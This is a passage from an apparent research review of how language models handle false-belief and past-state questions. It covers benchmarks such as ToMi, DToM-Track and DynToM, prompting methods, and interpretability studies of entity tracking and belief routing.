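| Model | Memory | Reality | Past–present sensitivity | First-order true belief | First-order false belief | Sensitivity to what the character saw |
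|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 100 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 98 | 86 | 84 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 83 | 37 | 20 | 32 | 66 | −2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 90 | 48 | 38 | 60 | 67 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 73 | 56 |

Davinci, in a later version trained to follow instructions, is the clearest case. It distinguished past from present very well, but its belief answers were the same as if it had named the latest location three times out of four, regardless of who was in the room. With 100 questions of each type, the standard error of the zero for belief is about six points, so the 84-point gap between memory and belief isn't due to chance. Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google, shows nearly as large a gap.

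The smaller LLaMA model, Meta's LLaMA-7B, had the opposite bias. It scored 83% on memory but only 37% on reality, and it did better on false beliefs than on true ones. It apparently favored the original location whatever the question was, which raised both its memory score and its false-belief score. Its false-belief score was 66%, against 25% for Davinci, but this doesn't show better theory of mind, because both models were insensitive to what the character saw. A model that can't work out what a character saw can default to the original location instead of the latest one.

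These calculations assume that every answer names one of the two containers, but the models could answer freely and sometimes gave other answers. GPT-3.5 scored 2% on second-order true beliefs and 9% on second-order false ones, and a model that just favored one container couldn't score that low on both. On related stories, Sclar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Wording can also affect scores. On a shortened version of the story, Flan-T5-XL's score on reality questions rose from 73% to 96% when Sclar and colleagues dropped the word "really" from "Where is the celery really?"

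Worked examples, pooled scores and a preference for one location therefore don't fully explain the difference between memory and belief scores. The comparison is still between a memory question that states which time it is about and a belief question that leaves the reader to work this out.

### Answering a belief question by going back in time

Arodi and Cheung tried to close this gap by treating a belief question as a past-state question. If Jackson left the bedroom at step 7 of the story, "Where will Jackson look for the apple?" should have the same answer as "Where was the apple at step 7?" Their system, Textual Time Travel, builds on the Recurrent Entity Network (EntNet), one of the networks that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested. EntNet keeps memory cells for people, objects and places, and updates them as it reads.

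The rule-based version works as follows.

1. After each sentence, the system updates the memory cells and saves a copy of them, a snapshot.
2. For each character, it finds the step of their final exit. If the character never left, or left and came back, it uses the last step of the story.
3. For a first-order question, it loads the snapshot from the step assigned to that character. For a second-order question, it takes the earlier of the two characters' steps.
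4. It answers the question from the loaded snapshot instead of the final state of the memory.

In the apple story, Jackson's step is 7, and the apple is in the envelope in the snapshot from that step. William never leaves, so a question about him uses the last snapshot, in which the apple is in the basket. The question "Where does William think that Jackson searches for the apple?" uses the earlier of the two characters' steps, which is 7, so the answer is again the envelope. A second version of the system learns to choose the step using predictions about which room the character is in.

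Plain EntNet answered every memory and reality question correctly but only 68% of first-order false-belief questions. Adding time travel, which chooses an earlier snapshot, raised this to 94% with the rule-based version and 98% with the learned version. Accuracy on first-order true beliefs barely changed, from 92% to 91%. When Arodi and Cheung removed the time-travel step and kept their other changes, the scores returned to about EntNet's level, so the improvement came from time travel.

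EntNet answers from the final state of its memory. It got every memory question right, so either that state still contained the apple's first location or the network had some other way to recover it. The network could produce the old location when the question mentioned the beginning, but it couldn't reliably identify that a question about Jackson also called for that location. This supports the idea that false-belief errors come partly from choosing the wrong time.

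### Where a belief is not a past state

The reduction works because ToMi's characters see everything in the room they are in and learn about nothing else. A character's belief therefore matches the state of the world at one earlier moment. The reduction fails in several other situations, one of which occurs in the datasets.

In one story, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry and leaves, and Sally returns. Asked where Anne thinks Sally will search, a model should answer "fridge". The rule assigns Sally the last step, because she came back, and assigns Anne the step at which she left. It then uses the earlier step, Anne's, and loads a snapshot in which the milk is already in the pantry. The rule-based version nevertheless scored 95% on second-order false beliefs. The trained network may have learned to compensate for the wrong snapshot, or the program may differ from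 the published description.

Stories set in two rooms cause a similar problem. Sclar and colleagues joined two false-belief stories about the same people, set in different rooms and with different objects. The system can't use a single final exit for each person to work out what they saw in the first room, because they have since been in the second. Textual Time Travel's accuracy fell from 92.3% on ToMi to 49% on these stories. A version of GPT-3 trained on ToMi also fell, from 98.5% to 51%, so Textual Time Travel's snapshots aren't the only cause. Both systems had learned ToMi's particular structure. Rewording the sentences lowered Textual Time Travel's accuracy by 54 points.

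The rule has other everyday exceptions. If Omar had put Nadia's key in a closed box and she came home without opening it, the rule would treat her as though she had seen inside. If Omar phoned her to say where the key was, her belief would change without her being in the room. And if a child thinks a Smarties tube contains Smarties when it has only ever held a pencil, the child's belief matches no snapshot of the tube.

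Sclar and colleagues proposed another reduction, called SymbolicToM. It keeps a separate record of what each character has witnessed, including what each thinks the others believe. To find out where Jackson will look, it gives a language model the sentences from Jackson's record and asks, "Where is the apple?" This turns the belief question into a current-state question about a shorter story, so the model doesn't have to identify an earlier time. Davinci's score rose from 25% to 96% on first-order false beliefs and from 75% to 96% on true beliefs, while its memory score stayed at 98%. Davinci could answer once SymbolicToM had removed the events that the character missed, so the result doesn't show that Davinci could work out which events those were.

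### Timelines in the prompt

The TimeToM method, from Hou, Zhang and colleagues' *TIMETOM* (2024), prompts the language model to number the sentences of a story and then list the numbered events that each character is aware of. The model answers first-order questions about a character from that character's list, after removing the sentences about people coming and going.

For second-order questions, TimeToM finds the times when both characters are present. In the story where Sally returns, Anne is present from the start until she leaves, and Sally is present until she leaves and again at the end. They are together only before the move, when the milk is still in the fridge, so the method gives the right answer. Textual Time Travel's rule fails here because a single moment, unlike a set of moments, can't represent an absence. The model gets TimeToM's answer as feedback on its first attempt,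 which it may then revise.

Across four models, TimeToM improved accuracy on ToMi by an average of 19.4 points over asking the question directly. It improved accuracy by an average of 9.6 points over SimToM, an earlier method that prompts a model to take the character's perspective. GPT-4 gained 29.5 points over the direct question and 8.2 over SimToM. The true-belief and false-belief scores below cover both first-order and second-order questions.

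| Method with GPT-4 | True belief | False belief | Sensitivity to what the characters saw | Memory and reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 90.75 | 25.50 | 16 | 100 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 61.75 | 74.25 | 36 | 100 |
| SimToM | 81.75 | 87.75 | 70 | 100 |
| TimeToM | 90.75 | 98.75 | 90 | 100 |

When asked directly, GPT-4 got every memory and reality question right but three quarters of the false-belief questions wrong. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its false-belief score by almost 49 points but lowered its true-belief score by 29. Much of the gain therefore came from a change in which answer it tended to give. TimeToM raised the false-belief score without lowering the true-belief score.

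Part of TimeToM's improvement on ToMi comes from its instructions. The prompt states that a character in a room is aware of everything that happens there, including where the objects are, and that a character who leaves is not. ToMi follows these conventions, but the direct question didn't state them, so GPT-4 had to guess. On BigToM, which has stories in more natural language and questions that also have two possible answers, GPT-4 already scored 99% on false beliefs when asked directly, and TimeToM made no difference. GPT-4's 25.5% on ToMi therefore did not reflect a general inability to answer false-belief questions.

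Hou and colleagues also ran a manipulation test of the kind described earlier, adding only the numbered timeline, without the lists of what each character was aware of. In the smaller of two Llama 2 models, the timeline raised the combined memory and reality score from 64.5% to 88%, but false-belief accuracy only from 28.25% to 30%. In the larger one, false-belief accuracy rose from 39.25% to 52%, while the combined score rose less, from 76% to 83.5%. The smaller model's results suggest separate difficulties, though the larger model's are compatible with a shared one. Because the combined score pools memory and reality questions, we can't tell how much of either model's improvement on it came from questions about the past.

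### When every answer is right

By 2023, the memory question no longer distinguished between the strongest models. GPT-4 answered all 100 memory questions correctly in Sclar and colleagues' tests and made no factual errors in Hou and colleagues' tests. ToMi's version leaves almost no room for later models to improve, so comparing memory with belief answers has the same limitation as it did with children. The belief scores of these older models are a poor guide to how a model released in 2025 or 2026 would do.

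This ceiling applies to an unusually easy question about a past state. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked models what a speaker had believed before changing their mind, and most of the answers were wrong.

For stories about moved objects, a better control question would be "Where was the apple when Jackson left?", like the earlier question about Nadia's key. The answer is the envelope if Jackson left before the move and the basket if he left after it, so a model that always named the first container would sometimes be wrong. Both this question and "Where will Jackson look for the apple?" depend on where the apple was when he left, but only the second requires the reader to connect what Jackson saw with what he believes.

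The stories would also need more containers. Sclar and colleagues wrote some in which an object passes through four containers and one character leaves after the first move. GPT-4 answered 97% of the belief questions about these stories correctly, and Davinci answered 39%. When the right answer is an earlier container, a model that chose evenly among the three wrong ones would name the latest in a third of its errors. Counting how often Davinci wrongly named each container could therefore have shown whether it favored the latest, but the published results give only the share of correct answers.

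## Recalling what someone believed before they changed their mind

GPT-3 could nearly always identify where an apple had been at the start of a story. Models have done much worse on some past-state questions that ask what a person used to believe. Nguyen and colleagues included 340 such questions in a dataset called DToM-Track, and all six models they tested did worse on them than on false-belief questions. In stories about moved objects, the false-belief questions were the harder ones. The reversal may have to do with beliefs themselves, or it may only come from the way the questions are written.

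### Scripting a change of mind

Llama-3-70B writes the DToM-Track conversations by playing both speakers. Each conversation starts from a scenario in which two people have different roles and goals, and each knows something the other doesn't. The scenario also specifies the turn at which each change of mind happens, along with the old and new beliefs. Each conversation has ten turns, numbered 0 to 9, and changes of mind can happen from turn 4 onwards.

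Before speaking, each character writes a line of inner speech that the other character can't see. The line opens with a fixed phrase, such as "I believe that" for a belief or "I want" for a desire. At a scheduled turn, the character is told to express the new belief in inner speech and to signal the change aloud with a phrase like "Actually" or "I just realized". A tracking program records each mental state, the turn it came from and whatever it replaced.

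In the earlier restaurant example, the customer, Alex, assumes Bella's Bistro takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, knows it requires 24 hours' notice, and Alex learns this at turn 4. This produces three kinds of question.

| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-update | Before turn 3, what did Alex believe about reservations? | Same-day accepted |
| Post-update | After turn 4, what does Alex believe about reservations? | 24-hour notice required |
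| Update detection | At which turn did Alex's belief change? | Turn 3–4 |

The pre-update question is a past-state question and the post-update question is a current-state question. Both have the same four options, so a model that ignores the words about time can't get both right.

Language models also check the results. A verifier looks for changes of mind in each finished conversation, which is kept only if the verifier finds every scheduled change and its F1 score is above 0.5. F1 combines recall, the share of scheduled changes that the verifier finds, with precision, the share of its findings that were scheduled. Since recall has to be 100%, precision only has to exceed a third. A conversation with one scheduled change and one unplanned change would therefore pass, and "before the update" could then be ambiguous. Further filters check each question's answer, wording and distractors, and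 remove questions that models didn't answer in a usable form. Nguyen and colleagues report no human check of the answers and no human scores.

### Scores on old and new beliefs

The finished dataset has 5,794 questions. Besides the three types above, it includes "temporal" questions, which ask what someone believed at a given turn, and 768 second-order questions, which ask what one speaker thinks the other believes. The table leaves out the second-order questions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on every type.

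| Model | Pre-update | Post-update | Sum of the two | Update detection | Temporal | False belief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 15.6 | 55.0 | 70.6 | 53.6 | 30.2 | 34.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.1 | 57.9 | 70.0 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| Ministral-14B | 30.0 | 64.9 | 94.9 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 42.0 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6 | 68.5 | 96.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 45.9 | 55.1 |
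| Mistral Large | 40.0 | 65.7 | 105.7 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 40.9 | 71.3 | 112.2 | 76.1 | 65.5 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| *Number of questions* | 340 | 527 | | 591 | 1,807 | 1,761 | 5,794 |

The sum works like the sensitivity measure used for ToMi, except that the options include distractors, so a model that ignores whether a question says "before" or "after" can total anything up to 100. Llama 3.3-70B's total of 112 is nearly four standard errors above that limit, so it clearly did distinguish the two questions. Mistral Large's total is less than two standard errors above it. The other four models have totals below 100, which doesn't prove that they ignored the time, because a model that guessed at random would total 50. But their scores give no evidence that they took it into account. (The comparison is approximate, since the dataset has more post-update than pre-update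 questions.)

If Llama 3.1-8B ignored which time a question asked about, it would pick the new belief about 58% of the time, the old one 12% and a distractor 30%, both before and after the update. About two thirds of its wrong answers to pre-update questions would then be latest-state errors, in which it picks the new belief. That is twice the share expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. This is a prediction, because Nguyen and colleagues report only the share of correct answers. Counting how often the models chose each option would show whether it is right.

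### Is it recency?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low pre-update scores to interference from the new belief as well as to recency. They also argue that the problem isn't just a matter of scale, because it persists in larger models. The gap between post-update and pre-update scores does shrink, though, from 46 points for Llama 3.1-8B to 30 for Llama 3.3-70B. All six models are also small or old by the standards of 2026.

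With only 340 pre-update questions, each model's score has a standard error of two to three points, which is too small to explain an average gap of 36. A bigger concern than the small sample is that all six models answered the same questions, so a flaw in the wording or the answer key would affect every score. The dataset has 187 fewer pre-update than post-update questions. If the program wrote one of each for every change, the filters removed more of the questions about old beliefs. Perhaps those questions were worse, or the language models doing the filtering also had trouble with old beliefs.

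Turn numbers could also confuse a model, especially when the count starts at 0, but the models averaged 67.5% on update-detection questions, which depend on turn numbers too. Ministral-14B had the highest detection score, 77.8%, but got only 30% of pre-update questions right. It could apparently find the change without being able to say what came before it. The models averaged 50% on temporal questions, such as "At turn 2, what was Alex's belief?", which also use turn numbers. Some of these may be easier because they can ask about a turn after the last change, or about a state that never changed.

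I find a different explanation harder to dismiss.

The instructions require a character to announce the new belief, but they don't require anyone to say the old one aloud. Alex might ask for a table tonight, and the reader would have to infer that Alex believes same-day booking is possible. Nguyen and colleagues don't specify whether the tested models saw the inner speech, where the old belief is more likely to be explicit. If the models didn't see it, pre-update questions may be hard because the text contains less evidence of the old belief, regardless of what comes later. Asking the same question about a conversation cut off just before the change would test this, because the later belief couldn't cause any failures that remained.

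If the new belief misleads the models, the reason could be recency or reality bias. Both predict the same error here, because "24-hour notice required" is the last belief Alex forms and is also true. A conversation in which someone gives up a true belief for a false one would separate the two explanations. If Alex had known the real policy and a confused waiter had talked him out of it, recency would lead the models to give the waiter's version, while reality bias would lead them to give the real policy.

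### Why false-belief questions were easier

On average, the models answered 44.7% of false-belief questions correctly, 17 percentage points more than for pre-update questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that tracking how beliefs change is a separate difficulty from classical false-belief reasoning.

However, their false-belief questions differ from the one about Sally's marble. One template is about what a speaker wrongly assumed about the other's mental state, and another is about what a speaker actually believed despite the other's assumption. Neither requires anyone to have missed an update, and the answer to the second may be the speaker's current belief. A model that always gives the latest state would fail Sally-Anne but could do quite well on these questions. The 17-point difference is therefore compatible with a single tendency to give the latest state, which would cause more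 errors on one set of questions than on the other.

The contrast with ToMi is also not a direct one. ToMi's memory question has two possible answers and refers to "the beginning", while a DToM-Track question has four options and may refer to "Alex's belief before the update at turn 4" without mentioning that the belief is about a reservation. Old beliefs may be harder to recall than old facts, as they are for children who remember what was in a box but not what they thought was in it, but the wording could produce the same result. DToM-Track has no question about a fact that changed during the conversation. A suitable control would be "Which table did Alex have before turn 4?" in a conversation where Ben moves the booking from table 6 to table 9.

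### When the question names the scene

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that wording matters. Its dataset, DynToM, follows a main character through five scenes, each with a short background description and a dialogue. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to plan the character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions, and then to write the scenes. Four people rated the plans, scenes and questions, and the researchers discarded or regenerated those with low ratings.

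In one story, John teaches people to operate equipment at a community centre and Beverly, who has a doctorate, teaches adult education there. John's belief changes in every scene:

1. Beverly may look down on him because he has less formal education.
2. She thinks highly of his practical work.
3. Her expectations of him may have risen.
4. She is glad that he was honest with her.
5. The two of them could bring their projects to the wider community.

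An "understanding" question asks for the character's belief in a particular scene. The wrong options are the beliefs from the other four scenes, plus the emotion, intention and action from the same scene. With eight options, random guessing would give 12.5% accuracy.

GPT-4o answered 80.9% of these belief questions correctly, close to the human average of 83.8%. One question in five is about the final scene, where the right answer is the latest belief. Even if GPT-4o got all of those right, it scored at least 76% on the four earlier scenes. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-70B scored at least 57%. Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size, scored only 41% on DToM-Track's pre-update questions, even though those have half as many options.

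At least some models can report a belief that a character has since abandoned. DynToM makes this fairly easy, because the question names the scene and the background often states the belief outright. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models can answer by matching the question to an explicit statement. That is less demanding than finding a change of mind and working back to an unstated belief. Smaller models still struggled, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.6%.

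DynToM's options would also make it a good test for latest-state errors. If the errors on a question about the first scene were spread evenly across the wrong options, one in seven would be the final belief. But Xiao and colleagues, too, report accuracy without counting which wrong options the models chose.

### Taking away what came later

If later beliefs interfere with earlier ones, removing the later scenes should improve accuracy. Xiao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with "transformation" questions, which ask whether a mental state changed between scenes, what caused the change or how the state developed. In stories extended to seven scenes, accuracy on questions about the change between the third and fourth scenes was 26%. It rose to 47% when they kept only the first four scenes.

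This looks like retroactive interference, but the change between the first and second scenes doesn't fit. The most material follows that change, yet accuracy on it fell from 56% to 53% when that material was removed. Cutting the later material also shortened the story and put the change between the third and fourth scenes at the very end, either of which might have improved accuracy.

The full seven-scene stories do not show recency either, since GPT-4o scored 56% on the first change and 34% on the last. Xiao and colleagues describe their results as U-shaped and attribute them to "lost in the middle", models' tendency to use information in the middle of a long text less. The six-scene stories fit a U shape better, with 64% on the first change, 50% on the second and 62% on the last.

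Transformation questions are an imperfect measure of memory, because a model could remember a character's emotions in both scenes perfectly and still choose the wrong explanation for the change. One question asks why a student called Melissa felt different in the second scene and offers sixteen options. The right answer is that a positive interaction with her friend Jerry affected her emotions, while "Jerry's reassurance boosts confidence" counts as wrong.

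Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave three models tables of the annotated mental states along with DynToM's questions. With the tables, Qwen-2.5-7B's overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 19.7% to 22.0%. GPT-oss-20B reached 14.5%, about what guessing would give. Forgetting the earlier states can't explain most of these errors, since the states were in the prompt.

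Llama-3.1-8B gained more from seeing up to four answered questions about the same story, which raised its score to 32.6%. Some of those answers may have contained relevant facts, but they may also have helped the model understand the questions. The model had no examples on DToM-Track, so its 12.1% score there may partly reflect difficulty understanding the questions.

### Newer models

*Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) later tested much stronger models on 20 of DynToM's 1,100 stories, with 71 questions each. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a Google model from September 2026, scored 84.35% overall, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4o and 77.7% for people in the original study. It scored only 43.75% on questions about why a mental state changed.

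Those two figures allow an estimate of how well Gemini recalled earlier states. DynToM asks why each of four states changed between each pair of neighbouring scenes, which makes 16 "why" questions per story and 320 in the sample. Gemini missed 180 of these and made about 222 errors in total, so it made only about 42 errors on the other 1,100 questions. Those 1,100 include 320 that asked for a mental state in one of the first four scenes. Even if all 42 errors were on these 320, Gemini would have answered about 87% of them correctly.

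The sample is small, and Wang and Tong ran the test to promote their own method. DynToM has also been public since 2025, so Gemini may have seen it in training. Still, Gemini's remaining difficulty on this dataset seems to be with explaining changes of mind, much less with recalling the earlier state. This doesn't show that Gemini would do well on DToM-Track, whose questions don't point to a labelled scene.

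Wang and Tong also wrote two sequences of events that differed only in one early detail, and asked models to predict the character's state of mind as events went on. Gemini's predictions for the two sequences remained different, as they should have, but those of GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved toward the same outcome. The test used only one pair of sequences. It also didn't ask the models to recall the early detail, so they may have remembered it but given it too little weight.

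Assistants that remember their users face the same problem in practice, because people's preferences change. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) tests whether a chatbot can give a user's latest preference, trace how it developed and recall why it changed. *CALM* (2026) pairs questions about the current state with questions about the state before a particular update, using the same stored history for both. Its memory system keeps old and new records and selects which ones to give the model based on the question. The system beat the strongest alternative by 3.7 points on current states and 9.3 points on earlier ones. As with Textual Time Travel's snapshots, part of the improvement may come from choosing the right time before the model answers.

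## Whether models select past values and believed values by the same internal process

Textual Time Travel answers a question about an earlier state by loading a saved snapshot of its memory. Ordinary language models don't save snapshots, but they could build a similar record as they read and find the right entry when asked. Otherwise, they would have to work out the earlier state from the text after the question arrives. Experiments on models' internal activity suggest that they do this, at least for one simple task. The experiments also provide some evidence that models select past values and believed values in a similar way, though the most relevant comparison is incomplete.

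### Seven boxes

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) give models a text that lists the initial contents of seven boxes, each of which can hold up to three objects. Up to twelve operations then put objects into a box, take them out or move them to another box. Finally, the model completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". This is a current-state question, and an answer is correct only if it lists exactly the right objects.

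Answers became less accurate as more operations affected a box. The best model in the original tests, a version of GPT-3.5, was still right in just over a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. The original GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the box's initial contents, which is a stale-value error.

Kim and Schuster also showed that evidence from a model's internal activity can easily mislead. In a 2021 experiment, Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes to read the contents of beakers from this activity, and the probes were right about 75% of the time. But most of the beakers were either unchanged or empty at the end. In the remaining 12.4% of cases, which required following the changes, the probes were right only 3.1% of the time.

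### No running record

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the boxes to test whether models update a record of the world as they process text. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each one through a stack of layers. When it processes a token, it can use the activity at earlier tokens. If a model kept an up-to-date record of what was in every box, the activity at the end of the text should show where every object is.

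The researchers therefore trained probes on the last token before the answer, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, an open model trained partly on computer code, the probes correctly located fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. At that token, the model's activity contained good information about the box being asked about and little about the other six.

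The model might instead have stored each box's contents at the sentence that last changed them. Tang and colleagues checked this by training probes on the box number in each operation. These probes found 29% of the objects that were in the box at that moment, and 13% of the objects they reported were actually there. For probes at the last token of the question, the figures were 63% and 57%. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from the text at the last token, once the question names a box, rather than building up the state sentence by sentence.

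The model could still apply the changes in order after the question arrives, starting in the lower layers. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes to read what the box had contained before its most recent operations. If the model worked through the operations one by one, the earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers. Instead, the probes could read the earlier and final contents at around the same layers, but read the earlier contents less accurately. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

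One operation changes only some of a box's objects, so a probe that read the final contents would also be partly right about the previous ones. Partial accuracy on the previous contents therefore doesn't mean that the models had a faint memory of them. The researchers expected the overlap between previous and final contents and treated it as a sign that the models process the operations all at once.

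Tang and colleagues asked only about final contents, so applying their findings to past-state questions takes some inference. If a model has no record of intermediate states, a question about Box 2 "before the last move" should make it gather the same sentences as a question about the final contents, except the last one. If it failed to leave that sentence out, it would answer with the latest state, because the word "before" had too little influence on which sentences it used. This error wouldn't require a general bias toward what is now true.

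The inference is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before answering. A model that lists the contents after each operation writes the missing record itself and can look up earlier entries in it.

### Removed everywhere

The same experiments suggest another way a model could give the latest state by mistake. When a sentence says that a jar is removed from Box 2, the models label the jar as removed but don't reliably connect the removal to that box. This label, which Tang and colleagues call a "remove tag", makes the model less likely to name the jar when asked about any box. This doesn't reduce accuracy in the original task, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object.

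Tang and colleagues predicted that the shortcut would cause errors in other situations. One test included an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat was in Box 3. Asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B left out the hat in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When the researchers erased the tag from the models' activity, the hat reappeared in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. In another test, a peach was removed from one box and then put in a different one. CodeLlama left out the peach in 62% of cases but Llama did so in only 1%, so the larger model can evidently overcome the tag in some situations.

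If the same remove tag operates when someone asks what was in Box 2 before the jar was removed, the model would tend to leave out the jar and give the box's latest contents. This would count as a latest-state error, but its cause would be the tag, which has nothing to do with belief and very little to do with time. Asking "Where was the jar?" would help test this explanation, because the answer is a box and the tag is on the jar. If models answered that question correctly but left the jar out of the box's earlier contents, the tag would be a likely cause.

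Stronger models also become less accurate as the number of changes grows. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 91.3% after one operation on the box to 57.3% after seven. Tang and colleagues also found that as operations accumulated, it became harder to read from the box number whether an object had been removed, while the less reliable label on the object stayed fairly stable.

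### Looking up a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The story may say whether each can see what the other does. If Bob can't see Carla, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown".

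"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" finds that Llama-3-70B answers by matching labels, a process called a lookback. For a question about what Carla believes is in the cup, it works roughly as follows.

1. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. Bob, the jar and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup alongside the label for the drink.
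3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token. It matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's label, "second".
4. It uses that label to find the second drink in the story, and answers "coffee".

If the story says that Bob can see Carla, another label connects the two characters, which lets information about Carla's action affect the answer about Bob.

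The evidence for the last step comes from copying activity from one story into another. The answer is "coffee", the second drink, in one story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. Prakash and colleagues copied the activity at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying it in the later layers changed the answer to "tea", but copying it in the middle layers changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. Neither story's question had "beer" as its answer, so the middle layers must have carried the drink's position in the story, which the model later used to find the word.

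This account fits well with the results from the boxes, because in both tasks the model stores information at the words that supplied it and retrieves it when it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues also found that models handle objects added to a box much like objects that were there at the start, using the same kind of information about position.

Models might also use a lookback to answer past-state questions. For "Where was the key just before Nadia left?", the model would have to connect "coat" to a point in time, whereas in the belief stories it connects a drink to a person. The model could answer "Where was the key at the start?" using only labels for order of mention, which might help explain why models find that question easy. Prakash and colleagues didn't test either question.

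Their main stories can't show how a model chooses between an old value and a new one, because each container only ever gets one drink. A character who didn't see it filled has no belief about the contents, so there is no outdated belief to report. They also found the process in BigToM, whose stories do include false beliefs. But each main experiment used 80 items that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes.

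### Swapping a small slice of activity

Steele and colleagues studied belief with sentences that give two values for the same thing, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used Distributed Alignment Search to search for a small part of a model's activity that controls the answer.

The method starts with two inputs that call for different answers. At a chosen token, it copies part of the model's activity from one input, the donor, into the other. This part consists of a few directions in the much larger space of the model's activity. Training adjusts these directions until the copied activity changes the answer as intended, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the directions on new inputs and compare them with random directions.

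They found a slice, which they call a value slot, at the token that names the colour. Replacing it with the slice from a donor whose colour is red changes the answer about Anna's belief from "blue" to "red". Across three model families, a slice trained only on questions about belief had 87% to 95% as much effect on questions about reality. The slot therefore seems to hold a colour regardless of whether it is what someone believes or what is true.

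The model chooses between belief and reality at the end of the question, in a second slice that the researchers call the router. To show that this slice selects a colour without carrying one, they used a donor with a different object and colour, such as a sentence about Ben believing that a hat is green. In every case, the model answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. It would have answered "green" if the slice carried the colour.

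The routers for belief and reality were also largely separate. Using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the intended effect. Erasing the belief router in the open model OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, as the answers shifted toward reality, while erasing a random slice made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model uses the router when it answers unaided.

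When a sentence mentioned neither belief nor reality, as in "The cup is", the models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. Reality is therefore the default, and we would expect a model that failed to select the belief to name the real colour. In a story about a moved object, the equivalent mistake would be a latest-state error. If models used the same router for past values, its failure could cause latest-state errors on questions about beliefs and on questions about the past.

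### From belief to the past

The transfer test described earlier comes from Steele and colleagues' second paper. They took a router trained on one kind of context, such as a painting, a belief, a hypothetical situation or yesterday, and applied it unchanged to the others.

They measured success by the flip rate, the share of items in which the swap changes the answer as intended. Even a random slice of the same size flips 28% to 38% of answers, so they adjusted for this:

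transfer index = (cross-type flip rate − random flip rate) / (within-type flip rate − random flip rate).

The within-type rate, measured when the slice is used on the kind of context it was trained on, was 1 in all three models. With a cross-type rate of 0.83 and a random rate of 0.37, for example, the index is (0.83 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37), or 0.73. The researchers set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism.

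| Model | Average transfer index | Lowest of three runs | Highest of three runs | Cross-type flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.889 | about 0.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662 | 0.741 | 0.79 to 0.84 |

All three averages are above the 0.7 threshold, but Qwen and Falcon each fell below it in at least one run. Transfer was clearly better than chance in every model, whether or not 0.7 is the right threshold.

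A slice trained on the past also worked for the future, with flip rates of 0.81 in Qwen, 0.90 in Pythia and 0.83 in Falcon, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for a random slice. Each figure comes from a single run. This shows the slice isn't limited to one tense, but it doesn't show that models select past values and believed values by the same process.

Steele and colleagues show the result for past and belief only as part of a chart for Qwen and give no separate figure for it in the text. They say that transfer between contexts was generally close to the within-type rate, with slices trained on paintings doing worst. The average of 0.83 doesn't show how well transfer worked between past and belief, because it covers all 20 ordered pairs of the five kinds of context and could occur even if one pair showed no transfer.

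Probes that identify a value's context provide some indirect evidence. They transferred well between similar contexts, such as "past" and "yesterday", with accuracies of 0.89 to 0.92, but less well between different kinds of context, such as past and belief, with accuracies of 0.53 to 0.76. The models' activity therefore distinguishes these kinds of context, even if one slice can control them all.

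### What Alice used to believe

Another experiment resembles the DToM-Track questions about what someone believed before changing their mind. Steele and colleagues gave larger models sentences about what Alice used to believe and what she believes now. A value slot trained on the old belief worked almost as well for the present one, with a transfer of 0.90. But each of the two routers gave full control over its own kind of question and had no effect on the other.

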